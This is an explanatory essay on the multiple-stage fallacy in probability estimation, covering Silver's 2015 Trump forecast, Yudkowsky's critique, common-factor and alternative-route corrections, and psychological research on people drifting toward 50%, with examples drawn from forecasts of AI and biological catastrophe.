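# The multiple-stage fallacy: do stage-by-stage estimates understate the risk of catastrophe?

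## What is a stage-by-stage estimate, and what is the objection to it?

To make a stage-by-stage estimate, a forecaster lists the stages that must all happen before some outcome can happen, gives each stage a probability, and multiplies the probabilities together. Engineers commonly estimate the risk of reactor accidents this way, and researchers do the same for catastrophes that have never happened, where they have no past cases to count. The alternative is a direct estimate, a single probability for the final outcome with no stages in between. The multiple-stage fallacy is a group of errors that can make a stage-by-stage estimate too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the dangers of AI, named the fallacy in March 2016, with a forecast about Donald Trump in mind.

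### Conditional probability and the chain rule

Philosophers disagree about what a probability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists three main concepts: a measure of how strongly the evidence supports a claim, a person's degree of confidence in the claim, and a physical property of things such as a radium atom. Estimates of one-off events mostly use degree of confidence. Someone who gives an event 2% is about as confident in it as in drawing one particular ball from a bag of fifty. Two people can give the same event different probabilities without either making an arithmetic error, so disputes about such estimates are largely about how people arrive at their numbers.

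A conditional probability is the probability of an event given that certain other events have happened. A fair die has a 1 in 6 chance of landing on 1, but given that it has landed on an odd number the chance is 1 in 3. The usual definition is a ratio, written with a vertical bar for "given":

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is greater than 0.

Multiplying both sides by P(B) turns the definition into a rule for finding the chance that two events both happen. Extended to any number of events, it is the chain rule:

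P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | all the earlier ones).

Suppose the chance of dark clouds tomorrow morning is 30%, and the chance of rain given dark clouds is 70%. The chance of clouds followed by rain is then 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. Suppose also that the chance of rain on any given day, whatever the morning looks like, is 25%. A forecaster who mistakenly multiplies 0.3 by 0.25 gets 7.5%, about a third of the right answer, because the 25% also covers days with clear mornings, when rain is unlikely. Using the 25% would be correct only if clouds had no bearing on rain.

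The chain rule is a theorem that holds for any list of events in any order. If the conditional probabilities are right, their product is exactly the chance that every stage on the list happens. Whether it is also the chance of the outcome depends on whether the outcome requires every stage, and no theorem settles that.

### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 Trump was leading the polls for the Republican presidential nomination. Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, thought the lead would not last and published an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, the stages were "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame", and Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance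 of passing each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1/64, or about 1.6%. Silver put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 2%.

After Trump passed the first four stages, Silver's numbers gave him a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of passing the last two. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky compared that figure with the 74% on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a candidate wins, so the price serves as a probability. Trump became the presumptive nominee when he won the Indiana primary in early May, as On the Media's *FiveThirtyEight vs. the Data Detractors* (2016) recounted, and he finished with well over the 1,237 delegates he needed.

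The 74% was one reading of a price that moved a good deal. Arbital puts the figure at 75% and dates it to late March, but it fits the middle of the month better. Rothschild (2016), in *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday's primaries*, recorded a rise from 74% to 80% on 15 March, a day of five Republican primaries. Silver noted that the price on the betting exchange Betfair had then dropped from about 70% to 56% by 1 April, in remarks that appear in Political Wire's *Trump Has to Win on First Ballot* (2016). On another market, PredictIt, the price fell from 67% to 44% in a week, as Athavaley (2016) reported in *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops*. So within about a fortnight, these prices ranged from 55 points above Silver's implied 25% to 19 points above it.

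The gap counts against Silver's numbers but falls well short of refuting them. His implied 25% was an average, as seen from August, over all the ways Trump might have got through four stages, including narrow escapes. What had happened by March was only one of those ways. If the average really was 25%, a well-founded probability of 74% could occur in at most about a third of those cases (0.25 divided by 0.74).

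Silver himself explained the failure differently. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he wrote in his May 2016 post-mortem that the early forecasts were overconfident and had no statistical model behind them, and that a single event is a poor test of a probability. MetaFilter's *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) gives his revised view that 2% or 5% was too low but 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who forecast elections from polls alone, observed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016) that the new number was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible. He doubted that Silver would have revised anything had Trump lost. In an earlier piece, *Did data journalism lose* (2016), Wang blamed motivated reasoning, arguing that FiveThirtyEight's writers disliked Trump, committed themselves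 early, and changed their views reluctantly as the evidence came in. If he is right, the mistake did not come from using six stages, and a direct estimate from the same people might have been just as low.

However, the form does have a weakness, which is that its result depends heavily on the probability given to each stage. If Silver had given each of the six stages 70% instead of 50%, the product would have been 11.8%, more than seven times as high and inside the range he later called appropriate. It is hard to see what evidence in August 2015 could have shown whether "Winnowing" deserved 50% or 70%.

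### Yudkowsky's three faults

Yudkowsky made his critique in a Facebook post. It appeared no later than 17 March 2016, when Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (jefftk, 2016) quoted its list of faults and replied to them. Yudkowsky had earlier called the error the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone, and people who know about it are rightly wary of long, detailed stories. Yudkowsky complained that a sceptic can exploit that wariness by dividing almost any event into stages and warning the reader that so many things could not all go right. He found three faults in the usual case.

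**Failing to condition.** The probability of each later stage must be estimated on the assumption that every earlier stage has happened. Yudkowsky guessed that Silver had instead imagined Trump as he was in August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. But if Trump reached the spring, he would have survived months of scrutiny and outlasted most of his rivals, and a forecaster who had watched that happen would rate his chances higher. This mistake is false independence, which means treating stages as unrelated when passing one makes passing the next more likely.

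According to Yudkowsky, knowing the chain rule is no protection, because people who imagine a surprise revise their beliefs too little, and much less than they would if it happened. He had no firm explanation for this, and suggested "some sort of reverse hindsight bias". A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's text gave an example from cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Kaufman had estimated the chance of revival from about thirty separate probabilities. By the commenter's reckoning, those probabilities implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and the long storage would go well. If they did go well, one possible reason is that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, in which case the technology for revival would also be more likely to exist. A forecaster who conditions properly has to think this way about every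 entry on the list, and the commenter doubted that anybody manages it for thirty.

**Ignoring alternative routes.** An alternative route is a way to the outcome that skips or replaces a listed stage. If one exists, the product gives the chance of only one path and so understates the chance of the outcome. Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's case. The Arbital entry differs slightly, noting that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight in the sixth never took place.

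The market prices suggest that alternative routes mattered more than Yudkowsky allowed. After the primaries of 15 March, Rothschild split Trump's 80% into a 64% chance of winning on the convention's first ballot and a 16% chance of winning after a contested convention. A fifth of Trump's total therefore came from cases where he failed to secure a majority of delegates. A forecaster who had listed "wins a majority before the convention" as a necessary stage could not have gone above 64%, however well he conditioned each stage on the earlier ones. Yudkowsky had supposed that the market's 74% combined roughly a 90% chance of enough delegates with an 80% chance at the convention. But on 14 March traders still put the chance of a second ballot at 42%, so they put Trump's chance of enough delegates far below 90%, and their total was high partly because it included a second route.

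By 1 April, Betfair prices implied a 63% chance of a contested convention and a 56% chance that Trump would be nominated. Silver thought these figures made little sense together, because both could be right only if Trump had a fairly good chance even at a convention that went to several ballots.

People tend to state probabilities closer to 50% than the evidence warrants. The error is limited in a single estimate, but it compounds when the estimates for several stages are multiplied. If six stages each warrant 90% but are given 70%, the estimated probability of all six falls from 53% to 12%.

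Splitting a stage should not change the overall estimate. A stage with a probability of 81% can be split into two stages of 90% each, and the product is still 81%. But a forecaster who finds 90% too bold and writes 75% twice ends up with 56%, and each further split lowers the product more. Yudkowsky concluded that someone who will not use numbers near 100% can drive the probability of anything towards zero by listing enough stages, even while inviting readers to supply the numbers themselves. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to do this. He thought the people most at risk of this error were those who had read about overconfidence and learned that events people call 90% certain often happen less than 90% of the time.

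Avoiding extreme probabilities lowers the final estimate when most stages are likely, but it can raise the estimate when one stage is nearly impossible. If a stage should be given 0.1% and the estimator gives it 5%, that error alone makes the product fifty times too large.

### Should forecasters give up the method?

Yudkowsky wrote that he had never used stage-by-stage reasoning and did not recommend it to others. Arbital quotes a stronger version, in which he calls it "a doomed methodology" and argues that if even Nate Silver could not get away with it, nobody should try.

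The three faults do not justify Yudkowsky's advice, because each has an obvious fix. A forecaster can condition each stage on the earlier ones, add up the probabilities of alternative routes, and assign a stage 97% when that is the right figure. A small product is not in itself a sign of error, since some outcomes do require many unlikely things to happen. One reader complained that the name makes it easy to confuse the claim that breaking an event into stages is a fallacy with the claim that people who do so often make particular mistakes. Yudkowsky argued for the second claim but gave advice that depends on the first.

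The gap could be closed if forecasters who know the three faults still commit them, and make larger errors than they would with a direct estimate. His remark about imagined surprises supports the first part. For the second, he offered little beyond Silver's forecast and Kaufman's cryonics estimate, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman answered that he had conditioned every number, and he defended the method as generally good. Many people who hadn't multiplied probabilities were also surprised by Trump's nomination, so Silver's forecast doesn't show that a direct estimate would have done better.

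Whether to trust such a product matters in practice for AI-enabled biological risk, the chance that somebody uses an AI system to help cause serious harm with a biological agent. Sceptics point out that an attacker would have to get through a long series of hard stages, and that help with some of them leaves the others as hard as before. Putting a probability on each stage turns this into a stage-by-stage estimate, which is very sensitive to its inputs. Eight stages at 50% each give 0.4%, while eight at 80% give 17%. If a common factor such as the attacker's skill affects all the stages, anyone who has passed the early ones is more likely to pass the rest. In 2016, a forecaster who was wrong about Trump got evidence of the error every few weeks, from a primary or a market price. Forecasters of catastrophic AI risk get no comparable feedback. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*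 that there is little empirical evidence to go on and that experts often fall back on their best guesses.

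## How can correct multiplication give an answer that is too low?

Defenders of stage-by-stage estimates reply to Yudkowsky that the chain rule is a theorem. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, jokingly gave the name "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" to the mistaken belief that the equation itself is false. The defenders are right about the theorem, so if a product is too low, either some of the numbers multiplied were too low or the outcome could happen without every stage on the list. The commenter accepted that both mistakes happen.

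Multiplying stages works when someone can count cases. Kaufman points to the funnels that businesses use to predict sales. Suppose 200 of a website's 1,000 visitors put something in their basket and 100 of those 200 pay. The rates are 20% and 50%, and their product, 10%, is the share of visitors who bought something. The 50% is a proper conditional probability because it is based only on visitors who had put something in their basket. A forecaster of an unprecedented event has no such group to count and has to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier stages had happened.

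### A common factor behind every stage

Suppose an actor attempts something with five stages, and forecasters don't know how skilled the actor is. There is a 20% chance that the actor is capable and passes each stage with probability 0.9. Otherwise the actor passes each stage with probability 0.2. For either type of actor, the outcomes of the stages are independent.

A forecaster who considers any one stage by itself gets

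0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34.

That is the correct probability of passing that stage, and it is the same for all five. Five 0.34s multiplied together give 0.45%. To find the true chance of passing all five stages, the forecaster has to work it out for each type of actor and then take the weighted average:

0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.2⁵ = 0.1181 + 0.0003 = 0.118.

So the true answer is 11.8%, which is 26 times the product. Each 0.34 was a correct probability, but not the conditional one that the chain rule needs. The conditional probabilities climb, because every pass is evidence that the actor is capable:

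| Stage | Chance that the actor is capable, given the earlier passes | Chance of passing this stage | Chance of passing every stage so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 0.34 | 34% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.57 | 19% |
| 3 | 84% | 0.78 | 15% |
| 4 | 96% | 0.87 | 13% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.89 | 12% |

An actor who has reached the fourth stage is almost certainly capable, so the last two stages reduce the total very little. Capable actors account for 99.8% of the successes. A forecaster who first estimated the chance that the actor was capable, and then the chance that a capable actor would succeed, would have reached about 11.8% without having to imagine any surprises.

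Yudkowsky thought people revise too little, and the same example gives an idea of how large the resulting error could be. Suppose a forecaster moves each probability only halfway from 0.34 to its proper value. The five numbers are then 0.34, 0.46, 0.56, 0.61 and 0.62, and their product is 3.2%. That is seven times the product with no revision, but still little more than a quarter of the right answer. So a forecaster can truthfully report having conditioned every number and still give an estimate that is far too low.

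Kaufman gave an example of conditioning from his cryonics estimate. He thought it fairly unlikely that simulating a revived person would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would very probably have cheap, powerful computers. He also conceded that it is very hard to imagine several surprises in a row as vividly as if you had seen them happen, and called this "a real downside" of the method and a reason to take its predictions less seriously.

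The size of the error depends on how much the common factor matters and on the number of stages. If capable actors passed each stage with probability 0.42 and the others with 0.32, the overall chance of passing each stage would still be 0.34, but the true answer would be 0.53%, only about a sixth higher than the product. With the original figures, the true answer is 1.7 times the product for two stages and 3.9 times for three. A critic therefore needs some reason to think that the shared factor makes a big difference to most of the stages, as well as pointing out that they share one.

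### An unknown pass rate

Real uncertainty rarely involves only two possibilities. A forecaster may believe that a single pass rate applies to every stage but have no idea what it is. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely when he considered how confident anyone can be that the sun will rise tomorrow. Under his rule of succession, after s successes in n attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (s + 1) / (n + 2).

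With no attempts yet, the rule gives 1/2. After one pass in one attempt it gives 2/3, after two in two it gives 3/4, and so on. The chance of passing six stages is therefore

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 = 1/7.

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 1/7, or about 14%. An actor with pass rate p passes all six stages with probability p⁶, and averaging p⁶ over all values of p from 0 to 1 also gives 1/7. A forecaster who writes 50% six times gets 1/64, or 1.6%. Both forecasters give the first stage 50%, and they disagree only about how much to learn from each pass. Once four stages have gone well, Laplace's rule gives 5/6 × 6/7, or 71%, for the remaining two, while Silver's numbers for Trump gave 25%. The 71% is close to the 74% that Yudkowsky quoted from the prediction markets, but only by coincidence, because nobody had reason to think that every pass rate was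 equally likely for Trump.

The general result is an inequality. Write E for the average over everything the forecaster thinks possible, and n for the number of stages. Then

E[pⁿ] ≥ (E[p])ⁿ.

The left side is the true chance of passing all n stages, and the right side is the product you get by using the average pass rate at every stage. With two stages, the gap between them is the variance of p, which measures how spread out the possible rates are and is never negative. With more stages, the inequality holds because the curve pⁿ bends upwards, so high values of p add more to the average than low values take away. The two sides are equal only if there is a single stage or the forecaster knows p exactly. Even if the rates differ between stages, the product of the average rates is too low, or at best equal to the true chance, whenever one common factor pushes all the rates in the same direction.

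The inequality depends on the stages sharing the unknown. If each of the six stages had its own pass rate, unrelated to the others, the forecaster would learn nothing about the next stage from seeing one passed, and 1/64 would be right however uncertain the forecaster was about each rate. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to raise the product only when it is about something the stages have in common.

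Another LessWrong commenter described an extreme case, in which a jar holds 100 jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. The chance that all 100 are blue is one third, because the first bean reveals the colour of the rest. Someone who multiplied one third by itself 100 times would get a number with 47 zeros after the decimal point.

### Evidence for a rival view

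The common factor can also be whose picture of the world is correct, rather than a fact about the actor. A LessWrong user called aront argues in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) that this is the main source of the error. On contested subjects such as the risk from AI, people usually estimate the probability of an outcome because somebody else thinks it likely. If a stage that the forecaster thought improbable happens, that is evidence for the other person's picture and against the forecaster's. aront compares this to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. On Thursday the trader should be slower to bet against the market on Boeing, because the market has so far been the better judge. This holds even if the three losing trades were made for unrelated reasons and the trader has learned nothing new about Boeing.

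This adjustment is hard to make in imagination, aront argues, because the forecaster has to defer to a view without knowing why it was right. But the arithmetic is the same as for the actor of unknown skill. A forecaster might give 20% to a rival view that each of five stages has a 0.9 chance, and 80% to his own view that each has a 0.2 chance. If he multiplies his average for each stage, 0.34, he gets 0.45%, although his own beliefs imply 11.8%.

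The size of the adjustment depends on how far the two views disagreed about the stages that passed. In this example, each stage was 4.5 times as likely to pass under the rival view as under the forecaster's, so four passes raise the probability of the rival view from 20% to 99%. If the forecaster had given each of those stages a probability of 0.8, four passes would raise it only to 29%. aront's argument is therefore strong when the two sides disagreed about the early stages. If both sides expected those stages to pass, a forecaster who gives a low probability to a later, disputed stage has not made this mistake.

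aront also gives a formal version of the argument, using a theory of how to be uncertain about mathematics. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has had time to prove them, and revises those probabilities day by day. They treat each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 50% means that the share costs 50 cents. A system of prices counts as a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

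Two of their theorems matter here. The first, provability induction, concerns a list of provable statements that a fast program can write out one after another. The price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof is far too long for anyone to have found by then. If the price stayed lower, a trader could keep buying shares cheaply and collect $1 each time a proof arrived. The second theorem is closure under conditioning. If the inductor's probabilities on day n are conditioned on the first n statements of a list, the result is also a logical inductor, for a theory that includes every statement on the list as an axiom.

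aront combines the two theorems. Take any list of statements that a fast program can write out and that is consistent with the starting theory. After conditioning, every statement on the list is an axiom and so is trivially provable. It follows from provability induction that the probability of statement n + 1, given the first n, approaches 1. This is true whatever probability the inductor gave to each statement by itself.

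Garrabrant and colleagues prove a related result about the probability that all of set theory's infinitely many axioms are true. A reasoner who gave each axiom an independent 50% chance would conclude that this probability was zero. A logical inductor's long-run probability for the whole list stays above zero, provided the axioms don't contradict one another. Under Laplace's rule, by contrast, the chance of passing n stages is 1/(n + 1), which falls towards zero as n grows. Each conditional probability gets closer to 1, but not fast enough to prevent this, because the rule gives zero probability to the pass rate being exactly 1.

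These theorems have little bearing on an actual forecast. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that their results hold only in the long run, "with poor convergence bounds", and describe the algorithm as impractical. A result about what happens as n grows without limit doesn't give a probability for the fifth stage of six. The stages of a historical event also don't come from a fast computer program, so treating the rival forecaster as one is only an analogy. The theorems still support the idea that a good reasoner comes to trust a source that keeps being right, but the simpler examples already support that. aront was only 75% confident that the post's claims were largely correct, and had seen no good evidence that stage-by-stage estimates come out too low in practice.

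### Routes missing from the list

Alternative routes are the other way for a product to fall short. If the last stage on the list is the outcome itself, the full probability is

P(outcome) = P(all listed stages happen) + P(outcome happens with at least one earlier stage missing).

Multiplying the stage probabilities correctly gives the chance that the outcome happens by way of every stage. The outcome may also happen by a route that skips a stage, so the product is a lower bound on its total chance. Suppose there are six stages at 50% each, and an actor who fails a stage has a one in five chance of finding a way around it. The chance of getting past each stage is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6, and the chance of getting past all six is 4.7%, about three times the 1.6% found by multiplying the original probabilities.

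In *Multiple stages of fallacy*, aront argues that people make too much of alternative routes. Five stages can happen or fail to happen in 32 combinations, but most of them add almost nothing to the total probability, because the outcome usually requires nearly all the stages. Kaufman defended his cryonics list in a similar way. He saw one main route from freezing to revival, and he thought the obvious alternative, reviving the body physically instead of scanning the brain and simulating it, had a chance of less than 0.1%. That estimate helps because a missing route worth 0.1% hardly matters next to a product of 10% but would double a product of 0.1%.

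A product can be a fair estimate of one route to catastrophe but too low as an estimate of the total risk. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five stages and arrived at a 2.6% chance that an AI with goals of its own would kill or disempower humanity. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the AI alignment researcher Max Harms objects that the five stages leave out other routes, such as people deliberately using a very powerful AI to do terrible things. Harms acknowledges that the blogger had considered that route separately and given it 8%. If the two routes don't overlap, the blogger's own numbers add up to about 10.6%, four times the five-stage figure.

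### How far the correction can go

A common factor can raise the answer only up to a point. The chance that all the stages happen cannot exceed the chance of the least likely stage, since every case in which they all happen is also a case in which that one does. This is the Fréchet bound, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who derived it in 1935. There is also a floor. With n stages, the chance of all of them is at least the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that figure is negative. The true answer always lies between the two, however the stages depend on one another:

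| Probability of each stage by itself | Lowest possible answer | Answer if the stages are independent | Highest possible answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% and 80% | 50% | 56% | 70% |
| Six stages at 95% | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| Five stages at 34% | 0% | 0.45% | 34% |
| Six stages at 46% | 0% | 0.95% | 46% |
| One stage at 1%, five at 95% | 0% | 0.77% | 1% |

The last two rows describe sceptics who both arrive at a figure just under 1%. The objection is a serious problem for the one who multiplied six middling stages, because a strong common factor could raise that estimate as high as 46%. The other sceptic relies on a single very hard stage, so no common factor can raise the answer above 1%. A critic would have to show that the 1% probability for that stage is wrong, or that another route avoids the stage.

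When the probabilities are small, the chance that two events both happen can be much higher than independence implies. If two safety valves each fail once in a thousand uses, independence implies that both fail together once in a million uses. But both could fail together as often as once in a thousand uses, for instance if the same fire destroys them. Engineers call this common-cause failure.

Success at one stage can also make success at the next less likely. Suppose half of a party's candidates are radicals, who win the party's nomination with probability 0.8 and the general election with probability 0.2, while the other half are moderates with those chances reversed. Each stage has an overall probability of 50%, so the product is 25%. But either kind of candidate wins both contests with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or only 16%. Something similar can happen in a project where a large team helps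 with skilled work but makes it harder to keep a secret, or where money spent on an early stage is no longer available for a later one.

How the earlier stages went also matters. The commenter who coined the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" described an AI development team that notices a problem and fixes it, then does the same with two more. The team has succeeded three times, but its record suggests that it finds problems only after they appear, so its chances now look worse if it has to prevent the next one. By contrast, the reader who criticised Kaufman's cryonics estimate beneath Yudkowsky's text reckoned that learning of success in the early stages would lower nine out of ten of the later failure probabilities and could occasionally raise others, though this was one reader's impression of one case. I know of no general rule that early success makes later success more likely by default,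 so a forecaster has to judge the direction of the effect in each case.

### Long lists can exaggerate risk too

Adding the probabilities of separate routes to an outcome can produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. The outcome's probability is the chance that at least one route succeeds, which equals the sum only if no two routes can succeed together. Ten routes at 10% each add up to 100%, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 10%.

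A factor common to all the routes lowers the chance that at least one works, because successes then tend to occur together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the actor is capable. A capable actor succeeds on each route with probability 55%, and any other actor with probability 5%. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is now 46%. Routes can also overlap because they share stages. Suppose two routes each have three stages, every stage has a 50% chance, and the routes share the first two. Each route has a 12.5% chance, and adding these gives 25%, but the chance that at least one route succeeds is 18.75%.

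People seldom write out such a sum. More often they call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leave the listener to assume that the total is large. Kaufman shows how easily the numbers can go wrong with the example of someone who gives a 50% chance to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China. Those figures are consistent only if neither of the two wars would happen without the other.

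Each stage is also a way to fail, so a stage-by-stage estimate that is too low overestimates the chance of failure. The first version of Kaufman's cryonics model had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He later corrected this.

So a long list of stages lowers the estimated probability of any outcome that requires all of them, and sometimes that outcome is safety. In *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms imagines someone who reasons that humanity must survive advanced AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Knowing little about a year like 2093, this person gives survival a reasonable-sounding 99% each year, and gets a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Harms meant this as a warning against filling in each stage with a vague impression.

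A common factor changes this answer a great deal. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI poses no danger, and a 10% chance that it has a 10% chance each year of killing everyone. The risk in the first year is 1%, as in Harms's example, but the risk over the century is about 10%, not the 63% we get by treating the years as independent. After thirty safe years, the risk in the next year would be only about 0.05%.

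Zack Davis wrote a dialogue about AI in which an optimist raises this objection against a pessimist. The pessimist argues that perhaps two dozen things will change once AI systems become more powerful than people, and that the solutions won't all work on the first critical try. The optimist suspects a multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose the correct probability of some claim is 0.9, and someone splits the claim into 24 parts. Giving each part 0.95 sounds confident, but 0.95²⁴ is only 0.29. To get back to 0.9, each part would need about 0.996. The optimist thinks the need for such an extreme figure suggests that the parts are not really independent.

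The example assumes the 0.9, however, and the two characters disagree about that figure. If the 24 parts fail independently and each works 95% of the time, then 0.29 is the right answer. The characters' dispute is over whether one underlying ability makes many of the parts work at once. The optimist points out that a sceptic could once have listed everything an image generator must get right, from hands and birds to pleasing colours, and concluded that nobody would ever build one. A commenter replied that developers had many attempts at image generation, because a bad picture does no particular harm. The comparison therefore supports the idea of an underlying ability, but it doesn't show that the ability would be enough on a first attempt.

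## Do people give each stage a middling probability?

Yudkowsky offered little evidence for the third fault he described, that forecasters avoid extreme probabilities. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have run experiments that bear on this claim. Many found that people tend to state probabilities closer to 50%, or to an equal split between the options, than the evidence warrants. But others found that people overestimate the chance of several things all happening, which seems to point the other way.

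### Equal shares

In 2003 the psychologists Fox and Rottenstreich published four studies of how the wording of a question changes the probability people give. One wording asks how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week. That brings two cases to mind, that Sunday is the hottest day or that it isn't, and someone with no idea which day will be hottest would give each a probability of a half. Another wording asks how likely it is that the hottest day of next week will be Sunday. That brings seven cases to mind, one for each day, and the same person would give each a seventh. People's answers leaned toward a half under the first wording and toward a seventh under the second, although both describe the same event.

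Ding and Feldman (2025) ran a preregistered replication of the studies, reported in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. They called it mostly successful, though the effects were weaker than in the original, and they found no consistent support in one item of the first study or in the fourth study. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, part of an atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

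Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, ran five studies and found a similar drift in people's probabilities, toward an equal split over whatever events the questioner had listed. They propose that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The drift was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but it still appeared among leading experts in decision analysis, whose job includes getting such probabilities from other people.

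A list of stages is one way of dividing up the possibilities, and the choice of division can change the estimate. Suppose someone knows nothing about an outcome that requires six stages. If an interviewer asks whether it will happen, an equal split gives 50%. If the interviewer asks for the probability of each possible ending (failure at each of the six stages, or success), an equal split gives success one-seventh, or 14%, which is also what Laplace's rule gives for six stages. If the interviewer asks a yes-or-no question about each stage, the person answers 50% each time, and multiplying gives 1/64, or 1.6%. The highest answer is 32 times the lowest, though the person knows equally little in each case. Real forecasters know something about their subject and drift only part of the way toward an equal split, so the gaps should be smaller for them.

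### What "50%" means

Some surveys ask people for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and the answers show a spike at 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies of the spike and concluded that some people write "50" to mean "fifty-fifty", as a way of saying they have no idea. The spike disappeared when respondents chose from a scale with explicit options instead of writing in a number.

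Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) point out in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* that such answers cause trouble for anyone who uses them as real probabilities. An analyst can at least ask what the respondent meant. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) did this in *Measuring risk perceptions*. They had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances.

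Irrelevant information can also push people to 50%. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described an experiment in which some subjects learned that a group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others learned the reverse. When subjects knew nothing else about a member of the group, they correctly gave a 70% or 30% chance that he was an engineer. They then read about Dick, a married man of high ability who was popular with his colleagues. The description had no bearing on his profession, but both sets of subjects now gave a 50% chance that he was an engineer.

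This matters for a stage-by-stage estimate because a 50% that means "I don't know" is multiplied in the same way as a 50% based on evidence. Someone who has no idea about any of six stages and writes 50% for each gets a probability below 2%, which looks like a confident forecast that the outcome won't happen. But the spike at 50% appeared in open-ended questions to the general public, and a forecaster who considers the whole range from 0% to 100% for each stage should be less prone to it. The surveys are therefore weak evidence of how often professionals make this mistake.

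### How far unsure people drift

In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), the economists Enke and Graeber measured the drift in online experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In one task, 500 people read descriptions of two bags, each holding 100 coloured balls. Bag A might hold 75 red balls and 25 blue, and bag B the reverse. A computer picked one of the bags, and participants knew the chance that it would pick A. They saw one, three or five balls drawn from the chosen bag, then stated the probability that it was bag A. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability using new evidence, gives the correct answer, so the size of each error is known. More accurate answers raised a participant's chance of winning $10.

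After each answer, participants said how sure they were that the best possible answer lay within one percentage point of their own. They expressed some doubt about 93% of their answers, and the more doubt they expressed, the closer the answers were to 50%. In Enke and Graeber's linear fit, when the correct answer was 90%, people with no doubt said about 83% on average and people who were half sure said about 70%. When the correct answer was 10%, the figures were 27% and 31%. Enke and Graeber also estimated that answers drift toward a point very close to 50%.

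The pattern held for questions about the real economy. A thousand participants estimated the chance that $100 invested in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would be worth less than a stated amount a year later. Based on past returns, the correct answers ranged from 1% to 99%. Less certain participants again gave higher estimates for unlikely outcomes and lower estimates for likely ones. Enke and Graeber found the same for inflation and the distribution of incomes.

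The drift toward the middle was larger on harder problems. In one version of the bag task, the mixture of colours was itself random within a known range, which adds a step to the reasoning but leaves the correct answer unchanged. Participants reported a third more uncertainty, and their answers moved closer to the middle. Enke and Graeber take this as evidence that uncertainty causes the drift, since they had changed only the difficulty of the problem. The stages of a catastrophe that has never happened are surely harder to judge than bags of balls, so the drift should be larger there, although these experiments didn't test such judgements.

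Two of Enke and Graeber's findings limit the conclusion. Participants were more confident when the correct answer was close to 0% or 100%, so the drift should be weaker for stages that are obviously near-certain or near-impossible. Enke and Graeber also tested whether people would drift toward a tenth instead of a half when there were ten possible answers instead of two, and the results were mixed. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a method to make estimates depend less on how the questioner divides up the options. It treats a judgement as a weighted mix of the evidence for an event and a starting belief about all the events, which is nearly the same formula Enke and Graeber use.

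The bag data are also relevant to Yudkowsky's other psychological claim, that people revise their beliefs too little when they imagine a surprise. If a bag is either 90% or 10% red, drawing a red ball should multiply the odds that it is the 90% red bag by nine. By Enke and Graeber's estimates, even participants with no doubts about their answers would have multiplied the odds by only about 2.3. Psychologists call this conservatism, and *Judgment under Uncertainty* reports that researchers had observed it repeatedly by 1974.

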